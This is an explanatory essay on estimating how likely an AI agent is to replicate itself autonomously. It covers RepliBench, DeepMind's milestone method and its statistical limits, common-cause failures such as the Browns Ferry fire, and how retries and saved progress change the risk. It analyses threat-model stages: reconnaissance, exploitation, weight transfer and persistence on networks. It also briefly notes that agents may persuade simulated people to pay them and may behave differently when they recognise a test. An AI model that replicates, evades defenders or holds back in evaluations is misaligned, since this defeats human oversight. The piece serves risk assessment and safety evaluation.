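A simulated task can be easier or harder than the real one. In RepliBench, models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Real people might be more suspicious, but a scammer can approach thousands of them and needs only a few to pay. An agent that recognizes a simulation may also behave differently in it, even if every technical detail is accurate.

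Such tests can still be informative if the evaluator knows whether they are easier or harder than reality. AISI called its simulated identity check simple, so every model's failure was fairly good evidence that they would also have failed a stricter one. A pass would have been much weaker evidence that a model could get past a real bank's check. When a test is harder than reality, a pass is more informative than a failure. Multiplying stage probabilities discards this information, because a 20% success rate counts the same whether the simulation was easy or hard.

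### The milestone method

The exact rule for multiplying stages requires conditional probabilities, which the milestone method is meant to measure directly. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2024 and used it on tasks related to "self-proliferation", a term close in meaning to autonomous replication.

The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order. For each milestone, they start the agent several times from a state where the earlier milestones are complete and record how often it passes. Multiplying the success rates gives an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

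To test a later stage, an evaluator can start the agent from a prepared state in which the earlier stages are complete, instead of running the whole task and discarding the runs that failed earlier. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 10% chance at each, for an overall chance of 1%. Of 100 full runs, only about ten will get far enough to attempt the second milestone, and there is a 37% chance that none will complete the task. If the evaluator instead runs 100 tests at each milestone, the agent is very unlikely to fail every test at either one. The standard error of the overall estimate falls from about 1 percentage point to 0.4, and the total work is similar because each test covers only part of the task.

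*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind's task "Implement paper" had four milestones, and that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From these forty failures per model, Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial would succeed.

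They could not get this bound by multiplying observed success rates, since those were all zero. Instead, they used a Bayesian calculation, which updates a prior (the beliefs held before the test) with the results. Their prior was that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely at each milestone. After ten failures at a milestone, the average estimate of its success rate is 1/12, or about 8%, and multiplying four of these averages gives about 1 in 20,700. The published bound is more cautious, set so that there is a 97.5% probability, given the prior and the test record, that the true chance is below it.

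An evaluator would need about 10,000 failures in a row to get an equally low bound from full runs alone. Forty short runs can replace them only because the method multiplies the stage probabilities, so the result depends heavily on whether multiplying is justified. The prior also helps make the estimate low. Giving each of four milestones this prior implies an average overall chance of 1 in 16 before anyone runs a test, or 1 in 256 with eight milestones.

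Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the same record with a different statistical method and listed the conditions under which such a record puts an upper bound on the risk. Every milestone must be necessary, and the agent must have no other route to the goal. The success rate from each prepared state must also be at least as high as the agent's chance of passing that milestone in deployment, whatever has happened before. They call this last condition the transport assumption, and the milestone tests do not check it. Even if all the conditions hold, the DeepMind bound applies to one complete trial, and the same forty failures give a much weaker bound on the risk from a long series of attempts.

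If a milestone is too difficult or dangerous to test, the evaluator can set its probability to 100% and still get a valid upper bound from the other milestones. This is safer than using an expert's guess. But the evaluator has to choose the milestones and the number of runs in advance. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an evaluator who chooses them after seeing the results needs a separate calculation to keep the stated error rate.

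Starting an agent from a prepared state can make a later milestone easier or harder than it would be in a full run. It can be easier because the agent's own work on the earlier milestones might have been messier than a human-written solution, or used up most of the available time. It can be harder because an agent that did the earlier work itself may know things about the machine that an agent starting halfway through has to discover. Evaluators could instead save the states from the agent's own successful runs and start later tests from those. That is closer to the definition of a conditional probability, but it works only if the agent succeeds often enough to provide a varied set of states. In the DeepMind case, neither model had passed even the first milestone, so there were no such states to save.

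### Comparing milestone estimates with full runs

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on tasks easy enough for the agents to complete, so that they could compare its estimates with actual success rates. Most of the ten tasks involved programming, arithmetic or puzzles, and each had two to eight milestones. The agents ran on GPT-4o or, for some of the easier tasks, GPT-3.5. The researchers ran each full task 100 times and tested each milestone 100 times. Tests of later milestones started from the agent's own successful runs at the previous milestone.

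The full runs were graded in two ways. The strict rule counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The outcome rule required only a correct final answer.

| Task | Full runs, outcome rule | Full runs, strict rule | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 30% | 36% | 45% |
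| Marathon pace | 25% | 20% | 18% | 23% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 72% | 67% | 75% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 38% | 32% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 46% | 39% | 48% |
| Food sales | 95% | 73% | 77% | 84% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 27% | 25% | 33% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 58% | 56% | 65% |
| Double then double | 96% | 96% | 95% | 97% |

The estimates agreed well with the strict results. Only the agent script task had an actual rate outside its 97.5% interval, and that discrepancy comes from a single success in 100 runs. Under the outcome rule, all ten estimates were too low, and seven of the actual rates fell outside their intervals.

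Of those seven misses, the Collatz and marathon results could be due to chance, because a success rate from 100 runs is itself uncertain by four or five percentage points. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the scavenger hunt and freon results. On the freon task, the method estimated a 56% success rate, but the agent succeeded 91% of the time.

Most of the freon error came from the list of milestones. The multiplication gave 56%, close to the 58% of runs that passed every milestone in order, but another 33% of runs reached the right answer without doing so. An agent can complete steps in a different order, skip one, or do a step without submitting it in the required form. In one task, the agent used marathons per hour instead of the kilometres per hour the researchers expected. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, and they expect the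 underestimates to be worse in complex tasks with more possible solutions.

The agent script shows how much the starting state can affect the estimate. Only 7 of the 100 tests passed its first milestone, and the tests of the second milestone started from these poor solutions, which produced the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The strict success rate in full runs was 1%, between the two estimates.

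Nine of the ten tasks in the experiment had success rates of at least 25% under the outcome rule, but evaluators most need the milestone method for tasks that agents almost never complete. The only task with rare successes had the largest relative error, but it had just three successes in 100 runs. The study gives good reason to expect milestone estimates to be too low when a task has several solutions, but it doesn't show how large the error would be for an event with a true chance of 1 in 10,000, for example.

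The same study examined a fallback that Phuong and colleagues proposed for milestones an agent cannot pass. At each step, the model produces several possible actions, and a human expert reads them, starting with the one the model was most likely to produce, and picks the first that would help. If the expert picks the i-th action, the method multiplies the estimate by 1/(i × (i + 1)). That factor is one half even when the expert picks the first action, so a task with eight trivial steps gets an estimate of at most 1/256, or 0.4%. The method gave that estimate for the doubling task, which the agent completed 96% of the time.

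Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators borrow better tools from research on rare events, and work on single model outputs has since moved in that direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses multilevel splitting, which concentrates sampling on the attempts that come closest to the event, and produced fewer estimates of exactly zero than the alternatives. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion for two small language models. Extending such methods to agents is harder because each sample could be hours of work on a network of real or simulated machines, and evaluators would still have to define what counts as coming close to replication.

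## Stages that succeed or fail together

Even if an evaluator scores every stage perfectly, multiplying the scores gives the wrong answer when the stages tend to succeed or fail together. Engineers who depend on backups know this problem well, since a second pump is worth buying only if it keeps working when the first one breaks.

A common cause is one condition that makes several parts succeed or fail together. Two pumps might share a power supply or stand in the same room, where one flood would reach both. They might have the same design flaw, or the same technician might have fitted both wrongly. In the flooded-cellar example, the float switch was a common cause and accounted for about half of the risk. The analyst could include it in the tree because it was visible in the wiring. A common cause distorts an estimate more when nobody has noticed it.

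### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were resealing a hole in a wall after passing new cables through it. They held a candle near the temporary seal to check for air leaks, and the seal caught fire. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), the workers tried to put the fire out at the seal, but apparently did not realise that a draught was spreading it on the far side of the wall. There it damaged cables that controlled the plant's Unit 1 and Unit 2 reactors.

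These included the cables for safety systems and their backups. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, reports that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. An analyst who had multiplied the separate failure rates of those systems would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing them all at once.

The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* reports that the fire began at about 12:20 pm and that Unit 1's operators saw controls and instruments behaving oddly twenty minutes later. They shut the reactor down at 12:51, but reactor fuel still gives off heat after shutdown and needs a supply of water. Within minutes they lost electrical boards that powered cooling systems. Then the main steam line valves closed, cutting off the steam that drove the main water pumps.

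At 1:20 the operators opened relief valves by remote control to lower the pressure until a weaker pump could push water in. This worked until about 6 pm, when the relief valves lost their compressed air and closed. The weaker pump still ran, but the pressure rose too high for it to supply the reactor. The operators regained control of the valves at 9:50 pm and restored normal cooling the next morning.

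The water over the fuel fell from its normal depth of 5.08 metres, but never below 1.22 metres. According to the NRC's account, the operators had enough water throughout and other ways to supply more. Lochbaum, who started work at the plant in 1980, writes that the fire brought Unit 1 close to a meltdown. Both can be true, because the fire disabled the planned backups together and the operators coped by using equipment that was not intended for emergencies.

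Engineers understood the general danger before the fire. The NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975* lists a 1974 industry standard on keeping safety circuits independent of one another. In 1980 the commission adopted rules requiring plants to separate the cables of safety equipment from those of its backups, either by distance or by encasing one set in fire-resistant material.

### The beta factor

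The simplest way to include common causes in the arithmetic is the beta-factor model. Beta is the share of each part's failures that strike all the parts at once. If each part fails with probability Q, a common cause accounts for β × Q of that and the part's own faults account for the rest. For two parts, the chance that both fail is approximately:

((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

Suppose two safeguards each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. But if 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause (a beta of 10%), that cause alone makes both fail once in 10,000 times, and coinciding independent failures add less than 1% to that rate. The total is about 100 times the rate you get by multiplying the two failure rates.

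A third safeguard of the same kind would cut the product to one in a billion. The beta-factor estimate would stay at about one in 10,000, because the common cause would disable the third safeguard too.

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) puts typical values of beta between 1% and 30%. For the two safeguards above, that range gives a joint failure rate between one in 91,000 and one in 3,300. The Reactor Safety Study's pessimistic figure for control rods, in which all three rods fail in 1% of the cases where one does, amounts to a beta of 1%.

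A replication stage succeeds when a safeguard fails. Exploitation succeeds when a protection fails, and persistence succeeds when nobody finds and removes the copy. A weakness that several safeguards share therefore helps the AI system at several stages, which makes the product estimate too low. For example, an organisation with one overworked administrator may have out-of-date software and nobody reading the logs.

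Shared weaknesses cause larger relative errors when the stages are less likely, so the lowest risk estimates are the most affected. If four stages each have an invented 50% chance of success, the product is 6.25%. If a tenth of each stage's successes come from a cause that carries the system through all four, the chance of completing the process rises to 9.8%. If each stage has only a 5% chance, the product is 1 in 160,000, but with the same share of successes from a common cause, the actual chance is about 1 in 200, or 800 times higher.

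### Limits that hold under any dependence

An evaluator who knows nothing about how the stages are related can still work out the lowest and highest possible answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use these limits, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, to study how often two language models make the same mistake. For two events with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

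max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The less likely event sets the upper limit, just as a weak necessary stage does for replication. For the lower limit, count the failures. If two stages each succeed in 90% of runs, each fails in 10%, so at most 20% of runs contain a failure and both stages succeed in at least 80%. The same reasoning works for four stages:

| Chance of success at each of four stages | Lowest possible joint chance | Product | Highest possible joint chance |
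|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 6.25% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1% | 0% | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

Dependence between stages hardly matters when each stage is nearly certain to succeed, but it matters more as the stages become less likely. With four stages, the true probability that all of them succeed can be eight times the product if each has a 50% chance, a thousand times if each has a 10% chance, and a million times if each has a 1% chance.

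Stages don't need to be close to perfectly linked for the error to be large. For two events, Gorbett and colleagues write the joint probability as the product plus a term for correlation:

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation, which is zero for independent events and can't exceed 1. If two stages each have a 50% chance of success and their correlation is 0.3, the chance that both succeed is 32.5% instead of 25%. If each has a 1% chance and the correlation is the same, the chance that both succeed is about 0.31%, which is 31 times the 0.01% you get by multiplying.

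### A hidden cause that stage tests miss

These limits apply when evaluators have only a separate success rate for each stage. The correct conditional probabilities would already account for any cause the stages share. The milestone method is meant to measure those probabilities, but it can miss a hidden shared cause.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple example. A task has two milestones, and some hidden condition holds throughout an agent's campaign of attempts with probability r. Every attempt succeeds if the condition holds and fails otherwise. Suppose the condition is that a network's owner has left it unmonitored, and r is 10%. An evaluator who tests each milestone on freshly chosen networks finds a 10% success rate at both and multiplies them to get r squared, or 1%. But an agent that passes the first milestone must be on an unmonitored network, so it will also pass the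 second. Its chance of finishing is therefore r, or 10%. With four milestones, the evaluator would get 0.01%, but the right answer would still be 10%.

Both milestone tests in this example are accurate, but the evaluator wrongly uses the second milestone's success rate across all networks instead of its rate on networks where the agent passed the first. Starting the second test from a saved copy of the agent's own successful run, as Højmark and colleagues did, helps if the saved state includes the hidden condition. A copy of a machine would preserve its settings, but not whether anybody was watching it.

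If an evaluator can't rule out such causes, testing the stages separately loses its main statistical advantage. Bishop and Povyakalo showed this for the software in nuclear protection systems, where engineers may be able to test only one component at a time. They did not assume that components fail independently, partly because separately written programs often fail on similar inputs, for example when both follow the same flawed specification. They calculated what failure-free component tests can prove under the worst possible dependence. For a system that fails only when every component fails, a given number of component tests supports exactly the same limit on the probability of failure as that number of tests on the whole system.

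Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that a chain of milestones has the same logical form, with an agent's success at a milestone replacing a component's failure. Suppose an agent fails ten runs at each of four stages. If the stage probabilities can be multiplied, its chance of completing all four is at most about 1 in 37,000, at 95% confidence. If the stages could depend on each other in any way, the limit is about 7%. Forty failed runs of the whole process would give the same 7% limit, and so would forty failures at a single necessary stage.

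Bishop and Povyakalo concede that their worst case may look too pessimistic, but they argue that it is credible because a single fault shared by two programs would produce it. An evaluator who quotes the lower limit should give a reason to think the stages of replication are not linked that tightly, even though few people would expect them to be. The forty failures don't provide one.

### Models that share strengths and mistakes

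Dependence between stages is a property of one system's runs. Different models also tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses, which matters when an analyst combines their results.

Researchers often study this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that would account for most of the differences in models' results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 common benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for a different collection of tests, but also presents evidence for up to three factors. A model that does well on one benchmark in these collections will probably do well on most of the others.

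The size of the general factor depends on the tests and the models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks. Across four benchmarks, it explained 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among the reasoning models that began to appear in late 2024. The 64% figure comes from just four models. Krakauer warns that pooling several years of releases inflates correlations, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 models on tests from human psychology. It needed two dimensions to describe the results, and the largest component explained only 39% of the variation. None of these benchmarks measures the stages of replication, so the strength of any general factor across those stages is a guess.

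Suppose there are 100 models and four stages, and 50 of the models can complete any given stage. If ability at one stage is unrelated to ability at another, about six models can complete all four. If a single general ability determines success at every stage, the same 50 models can complete all four. Multiplying the percentages therefore gives an estimate of about six dangerous models when there could be as many as 50.

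The general factor is much weaker evidence about a single model. Success at exploitation and success at persistence could be closely correlated across models even if, within any one model's runs, the first doesn't predict the second. An analyst who already has a model's scores needs to know how its runs vary, which a comparison of different models can't show.

Models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions they both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single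 model scored 90.5%.

On 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one of those 15 models was right, and this may be the more relevant figure for replication. A vote can't identify the one model that has the right answer, but someone trying several models on the same stage could often see which had succeeded.

Shared mistakes also matter for defence. A defender might have two AI models watch a network, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families helps, using 15 models that judged whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation between their errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The rate at which both models in a pair accepted the same false statement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with a second method it was slightly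 higher across families. Judging statements is very different from detecting intruders, but a defender would still be unwise to multiply the two models' miss rates without testing the models together.

### Uncertainty that applies to every stage

An evaluator's uncertainty about a system's ability can make the stages correlated in the estimate, even when the outcome of one has no effect on the next. Suppose the evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of completing each of four stages, or weak, with a 10% chance. The average for each stage is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives 6.25%. But a strong system would complete all four stages 65.6% of the time and a weak one 0.01% of the time, so the evaluator's probability that the system completes all four should be about 33%.

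The exact rule gives the same answer. Before the run, the evaluator gives reconnaissance a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the system is probably strong, and the chance that exploitation succeeds rises to 82%. After two successes, the evaluator should give weight transfer an 89% chance, and after three, the evaluator should give persistence a 90% chance. These four numbers multiply to 33%. Multiplying 50% for all four stages gives 6.25%, which would be right only if each stage still had a 50% chance after the earlier ones had succeeded.

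Evaluators have good reason to suspect that their errors are linked across stages, because they will often have used the same scaffold, budget and simulated environment for every stage. If the scaffold was poor, or the model held back because it recognised a simulation, all the scores will be too low. But this shared uncertainty matters much only if it is large. If the chance of success is equally likely to be 60% at each of four stages or 40% at each, the average probability of passing all four is 7.8%, not far above the 6.25% given by multiplying the average stage probabilities.

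The arithmetic is the same as for a hidden cause, but here the unknown is a fixed fact about the system, so the evaluator can learn it. A few dozen runs at any one stage would show whether the success rate was near 90% or near 10%, and the estimate for the whole process would move to about 66% or almost zero. But more runs of the same test won't show whether the test resembles the real world.

### When an early success makes later stages harder

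Dependence can also make the product too high. Suppose each of the four stages succeeds half the time in separate tests, but a successful exploitation alerts the defenders, who start looking for intruders. If this cuts the chance of persistence from 50% to 10%, the chance of completing all four stages is 1.25%, a fifth of the 6.25% product.

The choice of target can have a similar effect even if no one reacts. If the devices that are easy to break into are all too small to run the model, the system can't replicate on them, however well it scores at each stage separately.

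Both kinds of dependence can occur in one attempt, and it is hard to say in general which will be stronger. But shared weaknesses can cause a much larger error. If four stages each have a 10% chance of success, multiplying them gives 0.01%. Alarms and mismatched targets can make that estimate too high by at most 0.01 percentage points, while shared weaknesses can make it too low by nearly 10 percentage points. Overlooking a shared weakness is therefore usually the more serious mistake for someone deciding how much protection is enough.

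### Modelling the dependence

Risk analysts can fairly reply that they have known about common causes for decades and still multiply probabilities, with the dependence included in the model. The NRC does this in its own risk models. According to its current handbook, reactor operators have mostly replaced the beta factor with more detailed methods, though the beta factor can still be useful when data on shared failures are scarce.

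The NRC uses the alpha-factor model, which separates failures of two parts from failures of three or more. An analyst counts how many parts failed in each past failure event in a group of similar parts. In an invented record of 100 events in groups of three pumps, one pump failed in 95 events, two failed in 3 events, and all three failed in 2 events. The alpha factors are the shares of each kind of event, which are 95%, 3% and 2%. If each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance that all three fail is about 1 in 50,000. Multiplying the three pumps' individual failure probabilities would give one in a billion.

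Nearly all of that 1 in 50,000 comes from the two events in which all three pumps failed. If the record had contained only one such event, the estimate would be about half as large, and with four it would be about double. An industry may need many years of shared records to collect even a few of these events.

For that reason, the NRC usually models common causes of failure only among parts that do the same job in the same system. Its handbook describes a 1998 case at the Sequoyah plant in which the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. The NRC found no similar event across different pump types in the data for 2006 to 2020. It recommends treating this kind of link as an uncertainty rather than modeling it explicitly, because the data are so sparse that the added uncertainty would probably outweigh the benefit of including it.

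The stages of replication have less in common than two types of pump do. Reconnaissance and persistence are different activities and are countered by different defences, so a link between them is closer to the kind that the NRC mostly doesn't try to quantify. Analysts also lack a long record of replication attempts in which to count joint successes. They could still choose a beta factor by judgement and try several values, but the result would depend mainly on that choice.

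An analyst can also include doubt about independence in the calculation. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, start from an assessor's probability that two safeguards are "not worse than independence". Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of this for two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands. In the other 10% of cases, the safeguards might always fail together. The joint failure rate could then be as high as about one in 10,000, the same as with a beta of 10%, whereas multiplying the two failure rates would give one in a million.

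*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies similar reasoning to repeated tests of one system. The assessor states how confident they are that successive results are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated, and calculates the most cautious conclusion that fits those beliefs. Such methods don't require a record of joint failures, but the assessor must be able to justify each level of confidence.

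Evaluators could collect better data on replication than they usually do by testing all four stages on the same varied set of machines, instead of a separate set for each stage, and recording the results for each machine. If each stage succeeded on 10 of 20 machines, the record would show whether those were the same 10. This would reveal links between stages that come from differences between the machines, but not links that arise during a run, such as when an alarm set off at one stage makes the next one fail. It would also miss any weakness that all 20 machines shared.

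## Repeated attempts, saved progress and alternative routes

Even if we work out the links between stages correctly, the calculation so far gives only the chance that one attempt succeeds by one route. An agent that fails can often try again, sometimes from where it left off and sometimes by another route. Retrying can raise a chance of 1 in 100 million to near certainty or leave it almost unchanged, and we can't tell from the stage scores which will happen.

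### Many trials at the same odds

Call one complete run at the process, from the beginning until it succeeds or fails, a trial. By the same formula as for pass@k, if each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent with a 1% chance of success per trial has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 trials, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. This chance grows almost in proportion to the number of trials at first, then levels off as it approaches certainty. Four independent stages with a 10% chance each have a combined chance of only 1 in 10,000, but over 10,000 trials the chance of at least one success is again 63%. Few people would try that many times, but a program running unattended on many computers might.

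Any error in the estimated chance that a single attempt succeeds carries over to the estimate for repeated attempts. If an analyst multiplies the stage probabilities and gets 0.01% when the right figure is 1%, the analyst will put the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts at about 1% instead of 63%.

### Obstacles that stop every attempt

These totals hold only if the trials are independent. Suppose the agent always succeeds on the 1% of networks that have no working defences, and never succeeds anywhere else. Its average chance per trial is still 1%. If it makes 100 trials on 100 networks picked at random, it again has a 63% chance of succeeding somewhere. If it makes all 100 on one randomly picked network, its chance stays at 1%, because the defences that stop the first trial also stop the rest. Moving to new networks wouldn't help if the agent couldn't do a required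 step on any machine.

A hidden cause can therefore make an estimate too low for one trial and too high for many. In the earlier example of unmonitored networks, multiplying four stages gave 0.01% when the correct figure was 10%. Putting that 0.01% into the formula for 10,000 trials on a single network gives 63%, but the correct figure is still 10%.

Tests of AI agents show how strong this effect can be. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol attempted tasks on four websites from the WebArena benchmark, with no memory of earlier attempts. It succeeded in 64.3% of attempts on average. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the agent would have solved more than 99.9% of the tasks at least once in eight tries, but it solved only 73.6%.

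Agents with similar scores can also gain different amounts from trying again. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved finding and repairing security flaws in real software. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2% of attempts and solved 72.8% of the tasks at least once, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57.6% of attempts but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks every time and never solved 68, so its results varied on 44 tasks, compared with 92 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Applied to the single-attempt scores, the formula predicts that both agents would solve more than 96% of the tasks at least once, and it wrongly ranks GPT-6 Astra first.

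A small number of test runs doesn't show which obstacles are permanent. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Eight more runs, with modified versions of the agent, solved 7 of those 83, but according to the paper, the original agent might have solved as many with more tries.

### Learning between attempts

If an agent learns from its failures, the formula underestimates its overall chance of success. Suppose its chance of success on each attempt starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure. It then has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 10% if its chance on each attempt stays at 1%.

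In *LEAF* (2026), AI agents controlling robots retried 57 tasks that they had failed. Agents that started afresh each time solved 14 within three attempts, while agents with a full record of their earlier attempts solved 36. Even the agents with full records failed the other 21, so learning removed only some of the obstacles.

Evidence from software repair is weaker. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) tested whether remembering a failed attempt helps an agent on the next one, but the experiment was too small to tell. The results are consistent with anything from a slight drop in the success rate to a gain of 19 percentage points, from a base of about 30%. Detecting a gain of 7 points would take roughly two to six times as many tasks.

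*SEAR* (2026), another robotics study, found that agents did learn from experience, but that part of the rise in success had simpler explanations, such as extra attempts. When a model succeeded early, three short attempts did as well as one long session. Records from earlier work helped most when a model could do a task sometimes but not reliably, and added little when it almost always failed. False claims in those records also carried over to later tasks. If copies of an agent shared notes, one wrong note could make many of their attempts fail in the same way.

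Experience can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot* (2026), relying on outdated experience lowered agents' success rate by 54 percentage points when they had gained the experience themselves, but by only 11 points when researchers wrote the history for them and included a step in which the agent checked its work. An evaluator who writes an agent's history by hand could therefore misjudge the effect of real experience.

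These experiments involved robots and ordinary software tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how fast a replicator would learn. But they make it risky to assume that the chance of success measured on a first attempt will stay the same on later ones.

### What a failure erases

An agent that fails at the last stage may lose all its progress or almost none. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how much this matters over a campaign, a series of trials with the same goal. They counted attempts at single milestones instead of complete trials, so an agent that passes two milestones and fails at the third has used three attempts. Let B be the number of attempts, k the number of milestones and p the chance of passing each one.

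Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the start, so it must pass all k milestones in an unbroken row. Any particular row of k attempts succeeds with probability p^k. In a long campaign there are about B places where a row could begin, so the chance of finishing is roughly:

B × p^k

Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, and a failure costs it only the attempt. It needs k successes anywhere in the campaign. There are about B^k / k! ways to choose which attempts those are, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, or 24 for four milestones. Each choice has a probability of about p^k, so the chance of finishing is roughly:

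(Bp)^k / k!

Both approximations apply to long campaigns in which success is still unlikely. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance of success under full reset but multiplies it by 16 under full retention.

Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 1% chance at each of four milestones. The product is 1 in 100 million. Exact calculation gives these chances of finishing:

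| Attempts | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Many processes would fall between the two rules. If this agent could save its progress only after the second milestone, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts would be roughly 1 in 20,000.

An agent is close to full reset if it loses access to a machine whenever it fails to install a copy there, and close to full retention if it keeps that access and can go on trying. Milestone tests can't show which rule applies, because the evaluator sets up the starting state again before every run.

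### How far forty failures go

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied both rules to the DeepMind record described earlier, in which two Gemini models each failed ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts a model could make before its forty failures were too few to establish, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing was at most 1%.

| What a failure costs | Attempts covered |
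|---|---|
| All progress, by a simple bound | 169 |
| All progress, by a computer-assisted proof | 185 |
| Only the attempt itself | 10 |

The figure of 169 attempts assumes the highest success rates that are plausible given the failures. If the rate is the same at every milestone, it could be as high as about 8.8%, since an agent with that rate would fail all forty runs 2.5% of the time. The chance of passing four milestones in a row would then be about 1 in 16,600. A sequence of four successes could begin at any of the first 166 attempts, and 166 chances of that size add up to 1%.

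The simple bound is slightly too cautious because it treats every attempt as a possible starting point, including those partway through a streak of successes. The computer-assisted proof accounts for this and raises the limit to 185 attempts. At 186, an agent with the 8.8% rate would have more than a 1% chance of finishing.

If the same agent kept all its progress after each failure, it would have a more than 99.9% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. The forty failures would therefore be a reasonable argument for safety if every failure erased the agent's progress, but almost no argument otherwise.

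More testing doesn't close this gap. With 40 failures at each milestone instead of ten, the number of attempts covered rises to 37,061 under full reset but only to 37 under full retention. To support a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

Adding milestones also has a much larger effect under full reset than under full retention. Six milestones with ten failures each would cover 222,455 attempts under full reset and 31 under full retention. An analyst who relies on the larger number needs to be very sure that all six milestones are necessary and that no progress is kept after a failure.

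The calculation also depends on the conditions described earlier, such as the agent having no other route to the goal, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues did not test. It allows the agent to remember past attempts and change its approach, but only if its chance of passing a milestone never rises above the one measured in the tests. The researchers warn that the chance could rise above that level if attempts share a hidden cause or if the agent improves with practice. They present the limits as conditional and do not claim that either Gemini model was safe for 169 attempts.

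### Failures that end the campaign

Some failures stop the agent for good, for example because defenders notice it and shut it out. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) analyses a process in which each attempt at a stage has three possible results. The agent moves on with probability p, loses all chance of reaching the goal with probability q, or stays where it is and can try again. If there is no limit on the number of attempts, it passes the stage with probability:

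p / (p + q)

Suppose p is 10% at each of four stages. Multiplying the single-attempt chances gives 0.01%. If q is also 10%, the agent passes each stage half the time and completes all four 6.25% of the time. If q is 1%, the agent passes each stage 91% of the time and completes all four 68% of the time. If q is zero, the agent is certain to finish eventually.

For an agent that keeps its progress, the chance that a failure gets it thrown out can matter as much as its skill. Evaluators can't measure that chance in a test where nobody is trying to catch the agent.

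### Several routes to a working copy

Multiplying the stages of one route also leaves out alternative routes, which a fault tree would combine with an OR gate. In the earlier example, a system had a 6.25% chance of replicating by breaking into computers and a 20% chance by renting them. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9375 × 0.80, or 25%. If nothing is known about how they are related, that chance is between 20%, the chance for renting alone, and 26.25%, the sum of the two.

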